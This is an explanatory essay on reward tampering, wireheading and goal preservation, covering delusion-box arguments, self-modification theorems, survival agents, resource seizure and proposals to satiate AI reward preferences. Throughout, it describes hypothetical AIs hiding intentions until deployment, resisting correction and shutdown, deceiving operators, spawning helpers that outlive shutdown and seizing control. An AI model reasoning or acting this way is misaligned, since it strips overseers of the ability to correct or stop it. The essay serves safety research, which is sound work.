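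A later essay by one of the paper's authors, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, quantifies these doubts and deliberately errs on the side of optimism. It gives a 40 percent chance that the assumption about rational planning fails for at least 40 percent of extremely advanced agents, and a 25 percent chance that the assumption about bias fails for at least 35 percent. These are personal judgements, but they allow for many capable agents that never tamper with their reward.

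An agent might also discover, without experimenting, that it could take control of its reward signal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an AI with no opportunity to tamper during training could later reason about how its rewards had reached it. It might then see them as the product of a particular mechanism, and behave very differently once it had a chance to take over that mechanism. Its good behaviour in training would be a poor guide to what it would do later.

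The assumption of unlimited computing power matters less than it seems. Ring and Orseau used an uncomputable agent because no computable one can be certain of finding the best strategy. A real agent might overlook the box or misjudge how to use it, but such mistakes would only make tampering less reliable, not give the agent a reason to avoid tampering.

However, a real agent might have a reason for caution that the ideal one lacks. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that their four agents are immortal at this stage of the argument, so the agents have nothing to lose by using the box. A robot that rewires its own sensors could break itself or alarm its owners. In the calculation above, these dangers would lower the value of trying the box and so raise the threshold.

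The most important assumption is that the agent values its observations rather than the state of the world. If Omohundro's chess robot cared about winning actual games, it would have no reason to use the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's conclusion therefore applies to planners whose goals depend on their sensor readings, and a trained neural network may not be such a planner.

### Why greater intelligence doesn't help

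A reward-maximising agent has no reason to care where its reward came from, because its utility function counts only the reward it receives. People often feel that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that fake reward is worthless, but this agent values the reward even though it knows that it programmed the box and can still see that it is losing at chess.

An agent has an instrumental goal of causing an event if it has a reason to cause that event as a means to reward. Everitt and colleagues say this is the case when the agent can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. A more intelligent agent can cause more events, some of which will involve tampering, and its intelligence doesn't stop tampering from increasing the reward. They therefore expected tampering to become more common as agents became more capable.

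Greater intelligence could help to a limited extent, because a stronger chess player wins more games, which raises r and therefore the threshold for using the box. But at r = 0.99 the threshold is still only about 0.99, and a more intelligent agent is also better at finding out whether the box exists. The incentive disappears only if honest play earns the maximum reward at every step.

Demski and Garrabrant imagine that AIXI's programmers press a button to reward it whenever it does something they like. The programmers hope AIXI will use its intelligence to work out what they want. But controlling the button would bring more reward than pleasing the programmers, so AIXI uses its intelligence to get control of the button. It might behave well throughout training and wait until deployment to take control.

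The programmers could build the button into the agent as a sealed device that sets the rewards itself and penalises any attempt to modify it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that understood the situation would still have a reason to take over the device, and that a more capable agent would be better at getting past the device's defences. Requiring the agent to prove that its plans are good would not help either. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial, would also use the delusion box. It could prove that using the box is beneficial because the box does bring in more reward.

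## Would a capable planner replace its goal with an easier one?

Replacing its goal with an easier one would be a more drastic shortcut for an agent than using a delusion box, which leaves the original goal in place. Whether a capable planner would do this depends mainly on which goal it uses to judge the change. It will normally refuse if it judges by its present goal and can foresee the effects, but it will accept if it judges by the goal it will have afterwards.

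### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known argument that a planner would replace its goal with an easier one began as a joke in a tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. He was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to amass paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then much of space into paperclip factories. Bach proposed what he called the Lebowski theorem, that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". He named it after *The Big Lebowski*, a film whose hero does as little as possible. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about the tweet, notes that Stanisław Lem had a similar idea in his 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. Lem's smart machines first work out whether a task is easier to do or to avoid, and some of them play stupid so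 that people will leave them in peace.

The forum post *The Lebowski Theorem* develops the joke into an argument. Suppose an AI has the goal of maximising human smiles, which it counts using cameras. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had warned that such a machine might fill space with microscopic smiley faces. A defender of Bach's theorem would reply that the machine could much more easily make the cameras transmit pictures of smiles, increase the smile counter directly, or edit its own code so that its utility function always returns the largest possible number. All of these are faster and less risky than converting the solar system into smiley faces, so the AI would probably choose one of them. The same reply applies to almost any scenario in which an AI causes a catastrophe while pursuing a goal, so people use the theorem to argue that such catastrophes are unlikely.

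But only the last of these options is goal rewriting. The others are reward tampering. Ring and Orseau's argument covers reward tampering for a planner whose goal is a high count, but it doesn't explain why a planner would replace its goal.

The theorem also relies on the word "harder", and one reader of the forum post asked whether it assumes a lazy AI. Effort matters to a planner that maximises expected utility only when it uses up something the planner values or makes success less likely. Bach's conclusion would hold only if the planner gave the rewritten goal a higher score than hard work on the original one.

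### The chess machine and the pill

Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable planner would not replace its goal with an easier one. His example, quoted in *The Lebowski Theorem*, is a chess machine whose goal is to win games, not to increase its win counter. The machine predicts the result of any change to itself before making it. It predicts that a version of itself that increases the counter instead of playing would win fewer games, so it gives that change a low score and will work to prevent it. The argument also requires the machine to represent "games of chess" and "winning" correctly.

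The same reasoning applies to other changes of goal. In his lecture, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. From then on, it would use all its abilities to destroy what it used to value. Because a change of goal affects everything an agent does afterwards, he expects capable systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything about themselves.

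Yudkowsky made the point in 2011 with a human example. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die, and he can predict that he would kill them if he took it. He would be content to kill after taking the pill, but he has to decide based on what he wants beforehand.

Tomasik considers an agent that could rewrite its code to report the maximum reward whatever happened. In his view, the test is whether the agent judges this change by the values it has before or after making it. If its goal concerns the world, it will expect to stop working towards that goal once it makes the change, so it will judge the change very bad by its current values. It would also take care not to make such a change by accident.

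He applies the test to people using a version of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would make you believe that you, your family and the world were all perfectly happy. Suppose a parent gives full weight to their own happiness and half weight to that of each of two children, and everyone's happiness is 6 out of 10. The total is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. In the machine, the parent's happiness would rise to 10, but each neglected child's would fall to 1, for a total of 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11. The parent should therefore refuse, even though once inside they would believe that everyone was at 10 and the total was 20.

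### Three kinds of agent

Everitt and colleagues developed this idea mathematically in their 2016 paper on self-modification. At each step in their model, an agent does something in the world, such as making a chess move, and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be the one it already has. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's freedom by letting it make any change at any time. If an agent wouldn't make a harmful change even then, restricting its options won't cause it to make one.

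The utility function gives each step a score u between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so the value of a future is

u(1) + γu(2) + γ²u(3) + …

If every step scores 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value.

The paper compares three agents, which differ in which utility function they use for future steps and in how they predict their own behaviour:

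- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores every step with its present utility function, and assumes that it will keep choosing actions in its present way even if it modifies itself.
- A realistic agent also scores every step with its present utility function, but it predicts that its future self will act on whatever goal it has then.

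Suppose the chess program that can send a command to replace its utility function with "return 1" scores 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. If each game is one step and γ is 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. If the program wins half its games without the rewrite, its play is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. After the rewrite, it would have no reason to choose good moves, so suppose it would win only 5 percent of its games. By the original utility function, that is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

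| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent values the rewrite at 10 because its new utility function will give every game a score of 1, including the ones it loses. The ignorant agent expects to play just as well after the rewrite, so it is indifferent to the rewrite. Only the realistic agent both expects to play badly afterward and counts that as a drawback.

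The hedonistic agent would replace its goal even if it could win 99 percent of its games, because honest play would then be worth 9.9, which is still less than 10. The realistic agent would still make some changes to itself. If it could improve its search code and win 60 percent of its games, it would value that change at 6 and make it. Everitt and colleagues consider this an advantage over a utility function that punishes all self-modification, because some modifications are useful.

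### What the theorems establish

They prove (Theorem 14) that a hedonistic agent can do no better than adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the top score. After the change, every step scores 1, so the total is 1/(1 − γ), which no other plan can exceed. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave after the change. It knows that it will play terrible chess, but the new utility function gives terrible chess the same score as good chess, so this foresight doesn't protect the original goal.

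Theorem 15 concerns the ignorant agent, which assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in one self-modification. Under either plan, it expects to take the same actions afterwards and expects the world to respond in the same way, and it scores the results with the same utility function. The agent therefore has no reason to seek or avoid ways to rewrite its goal, so it might modify itself by accident, perhaps by damaging its own circuits. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant if their designers assumed that the agents' actions could affect only the outside world.

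Theorem 16 gives a reassuring result about a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy, meaning one that chooses the best available actions according to its original utility function. In every situation the agent actually reaches, its later policies will choose equally good actions by that same standard. The proof works one step at a time. Each action includes choosing the next policy, and choosing one that might act badly at the next step would lower the expected value. If the current policy chooses the best actions, it will therefore not choose such a policy, so the next policy must also act well. The same reasoning applies to every later policy.

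The agent may still change in ways that don't affect its success, such as how it would act in situations it will never reach. Hibbard had proved only that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification, which is also true of ignorant agents. Theorem 16 is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties.

Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by their original utility function, since they defined these agents as maximising it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a particular AI will be realistic. It is more useful for showing that Omohundro's argument requires an agent that can predict the effects of changing itself and judges those effects by its present goal. Greater intelligence should help with the prediction, but nothing in the theorems suggests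 that it would make a hedonistic agent realistic.

### Limits of the protection

Even a realistic agent may tamper with its reward. The chess program's original utility function returns the latest reward the program received. If the program could alter the chess software to report a win after every game, it would get a reward of 1 at every step, which its original utility function values at 10. The agent that rejects "return 1" because it is worth only 0.5 would therefore accept this change. Everitt and colleagues say that their result covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the agent receives. Bach's theorem is therefore right that an agent whose goal is reward would tamper with that reward, but wrong that it would rewrite its goal.

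The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly how each action would modify it. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that fall short of perfect rationality. These agents sometimes choose the wrong action, have values that differ somewhat from human ones, have an inaccurate model of their environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate. When such agents can modify themselves, their performance can deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that was well aligned can gradually become misaligned. For example, if each modification reduced an agent's performance by 2 percent of its current level, the agent would have only about 36 percent of its original performance after fifty modifications.

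Here the agent can end up with a different goal through a series of mistakes, whereas Bach had in mind an agent that decides an easier goal would be better. Realistic agents with perfect foresight are also still a long way from practice. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, describes the results of formal work on self-modification as conditional on assumptions about rationality, the preservation of utility and how agents reason about their successors.

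A realistic agent protects bad goals as well as good ones. If its designers reward captured pieces by mistake and later try to correct this, the agent will resist, because it would capture fewer pieces after the correction. Researchers call an agent's willingness to accept such corrections corrigibility. Everitt and colleagues mention two similar difficulties. An agent that is supposed to refine its values as it learns may prefer to freeze them, and an agent that is supposed to explore by occasionally trying apparently inferior actions may remove this habit. The argument that a planner would reject a trivial goal therefore also implies that the planner would be hard to correct.

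*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a possible way around this. It gives a procedure for converting a goal into one that makes the agent accept updates, and proves that, under a certain condition, the agent can otherwise act as it would have with the original goal. The proof covers goals that place no value on their own preservation. An agent with the converted goal would no longer protect itself against updates, so its designers would need to control who can send them.

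### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge the reasoning behind goal preservation. They focus on means-rationality, which requires an agent to take suitable means to its ends but doesn't restrict which ends it has. If an agent abandons a goal and so never achieves it, the goal is no longer its own by the time it fails. They conclude that the agent never failed to take a means required by a goal it had at the time, so it was not irrational.

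In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one critic adapts an example about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button to preserve it. The critic argues that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that while Marian still has the goal, she can't be failing to achieve it by abandoning it. The critic answers that irrationality consists in neglecting a necessary means to a goal, not in failing to achieve it, and that keeping the goal is a necessary means.

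For a realistic agent, the critic is right by definition, because such an agent uses its present utility function to score what happens on the second day. But someone could design an agent whose goal counts only while the agent has it, and whether that agent keeps its goal depends on how the goal is stated. Suppose the chess program's goal is to minimise the number of games it fails to win, and failures stop counting once it drops that goal. Honest play leads to 5 counted failures, since the program fails to win half its games. Dropping the goal leads to none, so the program would drop it. If the goal is instead to maximise wins, and wins stop counting once the program drops it, honest play leads to 5 counted wins and dropping the goal leads to none, so the program would keep it.

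Southan says in the same discussion that the paper doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals, and agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The disagreement is about whether rationality alone guarantees goal preservation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who considered agents with randomly selected desires. He found that rationality biases these agents towards preserving their desires but doesn't guarantee that they will.

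### Cheat-proof goals and badly specified ones

*The Lebowski Theorem* raises a more practical objection in support of Bach's side. If the chess machine understands winning well enough to recognise and reject every clever way to cheat, then it should also be possible to tell an AI to win as many games as it can without endangering anyone, and to ask when it is unsure. That would make alignment easy. If alignment is difficult because goals are hard to specify, then "win at chess" should be hard to specify too, and the machine's version of that goal will probably leave room for cheating. On this view, people who fear paperclip maximisers can't consistently dismiss wireheading.

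The objection is mistaken because an agent can protect a goal whether or not its designers wanted it to have that goal. For example, a realistic chess program that mistakenly values captured pieces would still not adopt "return 1", because it would then capture fewer pieces. An AI can also fully understand what its designers meant without having that as its goal. One commenter on the post expects an AI to end up with a goal that only correlates with its reward, so that it might fill the universe with chessboards piled high with microscopic pieces.

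However, the objection exposes a weakness in Omohundro's example. His machine leaves its counter alone only because its goal is about games, and designers who are bad at specifying goals could easily produce a machine whose goal is about the counter. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, say that if an AI manipulates its counter, we were wrong about its goal, which was always to maximise the number in the counter. This is consistent, but it makes the principle of goal preservation less informative. We can describe whatever an AI does to its counter as protecting its real goal, so we can't use the principle to predict whether it will cheat.

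The forum post also suggests, in answer to the objection, that a single failure to specify safeguards is enough to be a problem. Even if many badly specified AIs wirehead harmlessly, one with a stable and dangerous goal could still cause a catastrophe.

### Shortcuts that the agent doesn't regard as cheating

One commenter on the post proposes a "meta Lebowski" rule that a superintelligent AI takes the easiest shortcut that it doesn't perceive as hacking its reward function. Another gives the example of a paperclip maximiser that decides the universe is infinite and must already contain infinitely many paperclips, so it stops working without having altered its sensors or its goal.

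Goal preservation can't prevent this, because the agent has preserved its goal and the fault is in the goal itself. For example, if the universe is infinite, a utility function that counts all the paperclips in existence returns the same infinite total whatever the agent does. A function that counts only the paperclips the agent adds would not have this particular flaw. Designers could also prohibit shortcuts one by one, but the commenter points out that they would never know whether their list was complete. If they prohibited all shortcuts, they would lose the new solutions that make AI useful.

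A sceptical reader replied that an AI would need a kind of doublethink to both realise and not realise that an action hacks its reward. This is a good reason to doubt that a planner would deliberately deceive itself. But the paperclip maximiser doesn't need to deceive itself, since it may sincerely believe the universe is infinite.

Learning more about the world could also leave an agent with a goal that no longer makes sense. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven and then discovers that heaven doesn't exist. If a realistic agent's utility function then gives every possible future the same score, the agent has no reason to prefer its old goal to any replacement, including a trivial one.

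### A component that takes control

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Superintelligence and wireheading* that an AI with a goal about the world might still wirehead if one of its components became much more capable than the others. He imagines an AI made of modules that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict outcomes, rate those outcomes and choose an action. The module that chooses is supposed to select the plan with the highest rating. If it became very good at predicting ratings, it might choose actions that make the rating module give inflated ratings in future. It could even rewire the rating module and then protect it from repair.

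One commenter asks why the choosing module would aim for high future ratings. If its training rewards it only for making the current decision well, inflating later ratings would not increase its reward. This seems to be the main weakness in the argument. The existing rating module has to rate any plan to rewire it, and it will give the plan a low rating if the plan would harm the AI's original goal. The choosing module would select such a plan only if it aimed at high ratings from whatever the rating module later became, which would make it a hedonistic agent inside a realistic one.

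Whether this can happen therefore depends on how designers train the parts. Eurisko's self-crediting rule is a simple precedent, although it involved no planning. In a 2008 paper quoted in *The Lebowski Theorem*, Omohundro expected AIs to need internal "police forces" to stop their components from faking good results, and noted that the police might themselves become corrupt.

### Changing a goal to influence others

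Omohundro allows three exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their utility functions. An agent might have an odd utility function that refers to itself, such as one that counts the time during which the agent's stored utility function has the value zero. An agent might also delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use, to save storage. The third and more important exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent could deter attackers by giving itself a desire for revenge, even costly revenge, and letting its rivals see the change.

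Miller and colleagues expand on this exception, arguing that three conditions must usually hold before an AI would want to change its utility function. The AI must expect the change to produce better results by its old utility function, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least partly.

An AI can sometimes serve its current goal better by changing that goal than by acting as though it had changed. Suppose a villain has a scanner that reveals your utility function, and threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you change it. The scanner would detect pretending, so the best way to serve the goal you have now is to change it.

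Promises are a less violent example. Suppose an AI would gain 8 units of utility if Alice cooperated, and it promises her a reward that would reduce its utility by 3. Once Alice has cooperated, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice can see this, so she doesn't cooperate and the AI gets 0. If the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise reduces its utility by 10, it will prefer to keep its promise. Alice can then trust it, and the AI gains 8 − 3 = 5 by its old utility function.

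An agent's changes to its own preferences can also backfire. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one agent makes itself hate getting less than $80, and an ordinary opponent can see this, the first agent can probably get $80. But if both agents do this, they can't agree, and both get nothing.

These cases don't contradict Theorem 16, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself, and here Alice's behaviour depends on the AI's new utility function. The AI still judges the change by its present goal, as Omohundro and Yudkowsky said it would.

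This kind of change gives little support to the Lebowski theorem. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that predicts its programmers may turn it off, so it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off. Switching its goal to "return 1" might also reassure the programmers, but the AI would then have no reason to make paperclips, so it would gain almost nothing by its old goal.

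However, a series of changes can do more damage than any one of them. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both adopt a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful AI that aims to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, and which threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now aims to rid the universe of paperclips, although it judged each change to be an improvement at the time. It could have avoided this by including in its first change a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original goal.

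Competition could push this process much further. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for the resources they need to survive. Falling slightly behind is fatal, and the AIs can't agree to compete less. Each could gain an advantage by giving a little more weight to being a trustworthy ally or a dangerous enemy, and a little less to its original goal. The survivors might end up with almost the same utility function, devoted almost entirely to influencing other AIs. This goal would be far from trivial to satisfy, since an AI would have to keep outcompeting its rivals.

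## Would an AI that had secured maximum reward stop acting?

An AI that has secured the highest possible reward might have nothing left to do. This failure would be fairly harmless, because its designers would switch off the idle machine and try another design. According to AISafety.info, wireheading could be benign if the AI simply stops, but a powerful AI might act to prevent people from interfering. The outcome depends mainly on how the AI's objective scores possible futures, especially those in which the AI is no longer running.

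Some people infer from Bach's Lebowski theorem that an easily hacked reward makes an AI safer. They reason that an AI clever enough to hack its reward has no need to become any cleverer, so it will take the easy reward and stop improving before it becomes dangerous. On this view, research that makes rewards harder to tamper with could do harm, because it would remove the easy reward without necessarily giving the AI a better goal.

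Companies want AIs that do useful work, though, so they will try to close any loophole that leaves a product idle, whether or not safety researchers help them. The valve would work only until someone built an AI without the loophole. The proposal also assumes that an AI with full reward stops acting. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicts nearly the opposite, that an agent with an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop".

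### When every future scores the same

Suppose the chess program has replaced its utility function with "return 1". Every future then scores 1, including those in which someone switches it off, so all its actions have the same value. The program has no reason to resist its operators, but it has no reason to stop acting either, so some other part of its design must determine what it does. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking the tied action that comes first in a fixed order. Such an agent will be inert if that action is to do nothing, but will keep trying to move a pawn if that is the first action instead.

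The reassuring view fits best when an agent is indifferent between all outcomes, because such an agent has nothing to use its competence for. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a highly capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes would cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, because the danger comes from extraordinary competence.

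But a very small preference is enough to break a tie. If the designers also subtracted a millionth of a point for each second of computing, the program would prefer futures in which it computed less, and might favor being switched off. An equally small bonus for staying on would make it resist shutdown.

Whether an agent would protect "return 1" depends on how it judges future steps. A hedonistic agent judges each step by the goal it will have at that step. If someone restored its old function, later steps would score less than 1, so it has a reason to prevent this. Everitt and colleagues have this kind of agent in mind when they describe the program as guarding "return 1" against anyone who might restore the old function. A realistic agent that had somehow acquired "return 1" would judge later steps by its current goal and score them all as 1, so it wouldn't care whether the old function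 was restored. Since only a hedonistic agent would deliberately adopt the trivial goal, any agent that chooses it also has a reason to protect it.

### When reward depends on staying switched on

Most reward-maximising agents are not indifferent to being switched off, because they receive reward only while they are running. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, and after each step there is a 1 percent chance that something shuts it down for good. Its expected total is

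1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/0.01 = 100.

If the agent can cut the risk to 0.1 percent per step, the expected total rises to 1/0.001 = 1,000. The agent already had the maximum reward at each step, but it can get ten times as much overall by becoming harder to switch off. Cutting the risk to 0.01 percent would raise the total to 10,000, so each tenfold cut in risk adds more reward than the one before.

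The agent has much less to protect if its reward will end soon. The table gives its expected total reward when only a limited number of steps count. The last column gives the probability of success above which trying to overpower its operators would be worthwhile for the agent. It assumes that success would get the agent the lower risk and that failure would mean immediate shutdown with no further reward.

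| Steps that count | Total at 1% risk | Total at 0.1% risk | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 96% |
| 100 | 63 | 95 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 632 | 16% |
| No limit | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

An agent with ten steps left would need to be almost certain of winning, while an agent with an unlimited future would accept a 90% chance of being shut down. Both agents want the same reward and face the same risks, so the difference comes entirely from how far ahead they look.

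A short horizon helps in this way only if it ends at a fixed time. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, but that window moves forward with each step, so after a thousand steps the agent has as much future to protect as it had at the beginning.

A critic of the safety valve gives a more physical example, an agent whose goal is to send as much current as possible through a particular wire. If the goal covers only the next moment, the agent might run a high voltage through its own circuits and destroy itself in the laboratory. If the goal extends into the distant future, the agent would do better to gather all the energy it can and turn it into current gradually, which would put it in competition with everyone else who uses energy.

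### Ring and Orseau's survival agent

Ring and Orseau connect reward with survival in the second half of their 2011 paper, where agents are no longer immortal. They place each agent's code inside its environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. An agent dies if a change to its code stops it from pursuing its utility function.

They compared the reward-maximising agent with a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They stated (Statement 6) that, under certain conditions, the best possible reward-maximising agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent. While its original code is running, the reward-maximiser programs the box to report a reward of 1. If something replaces that code, the replacement makes the box report 0. The reward-maximiser therefore gets 1 exactly when the survival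 agent would score 1. Because both agents also look equally far ahead, they assign the same value to any given plan.

The result depends on three special assumptions:

- The agent's code can be only the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box report 0.
- While the box overwrites its reward, the agent can still watch for threats, and can even see what its true reward would have been.
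- The agent already knows how its environment works and has nothing to learn.

In Ring and Orseau's example, the reward-maximiser protects its code only because the assumption about the simpleton guarantees that it would lose all its reward if the code changed. If someone could instead install a different program that also made the box report 1, the reward-maximiser would have no reason to resist, since the reward would keep coming. A survival agent would still resist, because its original code would be gone.

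Ring and Orseau admit that this is a special case, but they expect that a real reward-maximising agent with a delusion box could behave like a survival agent "under reasonable circumstances", and that an agent which had to learn about its environment would come to do the same. This is plausible when the most likely change to an agent is that its owners switch it off or repair it, because either would probably end the fake reward.

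However, a survival agent need not be aggressive. Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Their Statement 5 describes an agent that becomes too timid to explore. In their example, whenever the agent takes a certain action, the environment deletes its code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this pattern, it never takes that action again, so it would never discover if the action became safe. Such an agent might settle into a narrow routine that looked much like inactivity from outside.

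Survival is harder for the prediction-seeking agent. It needs information about the world to avoid danger, but the world is harder to predict than a stream of zeros, so it makes more wrong predictions when it watches more closely for threats.

### Why a secure agent might want more resources

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a wireheaded AI might seize enormous resources. Even a heroin addict who has lost interest in the world works to keep up the supply. Holding the reward at its maximum might take almost none of the AI's time or computing power. Since it values nothing except reward, it would put everything else it had into making the reward last longer or protecting it from disruption. It could always add another backup system, and if it ran out of ideas for protecting itself, it could build more computers to search for new ideas.

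Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for an AI diverting most resources to infrastructure at humanity's expense, according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of his chapter. The argument applies to an AI that maximises expected utility and is too powerful for any rival to stop. A weaker AI would have to consider that grabbing resources might provoke the shutdown it wanted to avoid.

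The argument also relies on the AI never being completely certain that its reward is safe. Bostrom considers this uncertainty normal for a rational agent. An agent whose goal was to make exactly one million paperclips would have reason to keep recounting them, because it could never rule out a mistake. A defender of the safety valve replied that a wireheading AI could more easily edit its own forecasts to predict a 100 percent chance of survival than take over the universe. But an agent that judged this edit by its present forecasts would see that the edit made its reward no safer. An agent that made the edit anyway would see no further gain in protecting itself, and in this respect would resemble the indifferent chess program.

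Cohen and colleagues reach a conclusion like Bostrom's from six explicit assumptions. They use the four discussed earlier to argue that the agent would discover that its reward depends on what its camera sees, and the other two to argue that tampering with the reward would probably lead to catastrophe. One of these two is that an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out, so there is probably some way for it to gain lasting control of the reward. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win, which in this case is a contest with humanity for control of resources and infrastructure.

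The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, which presents the argument for general readers, explains why the agent would not settle for moderate security. The agent's goal is for its camera to see a 1 for ever, but asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans could damage the camera. More energy could always reduce these risks a little further, so the agent would try to use all the energy on Earth to build and maintain a fortress around the camera, which would leave none for people.

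This reasoning shows that extra energy would have some use, but the benefit of the last few joules would be tiny. An agent with any real chance of losing a war over them would be better off without them. But if the agent can defeat humanity at almost no risk, as assumed above, and places no value on human lives, even a tiny benefit is reason enough to fight. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether any AI will become that much more powerful than everyone who might oppose it.

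*AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* rates both of the later assumptions as likely to hold. It assigns a 15 percent chance that the assumption about what is possible fails for at least a tenth of extremely advanced agents, and a 5 percent chance that the assumption about winning fails for at least one in a hundred. After adding the chances that laws, surveillance or restraint would prevent such agents, it puts humanity's chance of survival at no more than 61 percent. These estimates apply to AI able to take over the world, not to AI that only matches human ability.

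The same essay explains why switching off such an agent might not end the danger. The agent could first start a helper program whose only aim was to secure the reward channel. The helper would keep running after the agent had stopped, even if the channel then led to a computer with no power.

The danger could also arise before the agent tampered with its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the prospect of tampering would give an AI reasons to preserve itself and deceive its operators. The operators might stop it if it tried too early, so it would first seek enough power to prevent that.

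Current systems are far from this powerful, but they can already act extensively on the outside world in pursuit of a score. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face kept up their attack for several days, though they had not yet secured the score they were seeking.

### Giving the agent less to gain

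If the danger comes from what an agent could still gain, designers could try to limit that gain by capping the reward. Without a cap, there is no maximum to reach, and an AI could keep converting matter into computer memory to store an ever larger number. But Ring and Orseau's agent still has a reason to survive, even though it can never get more than 1 per step.

A stricter proposal is to build an agent that cares only whether it receives a reward of exactly 1, and treats every other number as 0. It would seize control only if that gave it a better chance of receiving the 1. If its operators reward cooperation 99 percent of the time and a takeover would succeed 90 percent of the time, the agent should cooperate.

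It is hard to ensure that cooperating gives the AI better odds than trying to take control. Operators may punish an innocent agent by mistake, which makes cooperation less attractive, or they may fail to notice a real takeover. An AI that thinks millions of times faster than people might also finish taking control before anyone could respond. The person who made the proposal doubted that it would be safe.

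*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, develops a similar idea for AIs that want high scores. The safety valve leaves reward where an AI can steal it, whereas Redwood proposes that developers give it openly. In one example, an AI would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any plan with more than a 1 percent chance of ending in 0. The developers give it a reward of 1 for each task unless they catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work.

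According to Redwood, an AI with no other unintended preferences would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep rewarding it. If it were 90 percent confident of this, it would need about an 89 percent chance of success. The developers' reputation for keeping promises therefore matters almost as much as the size of the reward.

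The threshold offers little protection against an AI so powerful that it is nearly certain to succeed, and Redwood agrees that the method would not work indefinitely. The method also depends on the AI wanting something that developers can supply one task at a time. An AI that wanted influence over its successors, or reward far into the future, would remain unsatisfied. Satisfying only some of an AI's wants could make things worse. If 90 percent of its motivation were for reward and 10 percent for power, giving it the reward would leave it acting mainly on its desire for power, though it would still have a reason to avoid being caught.

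Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests preparing for this during training. Developers would try to ensure that any reward hacking came from one relatively safe motive, such as a desire for a high score. Once the AI was in use, they could promise it the maximum score whatever it did, which would ideally give it no reason to act on that motive.

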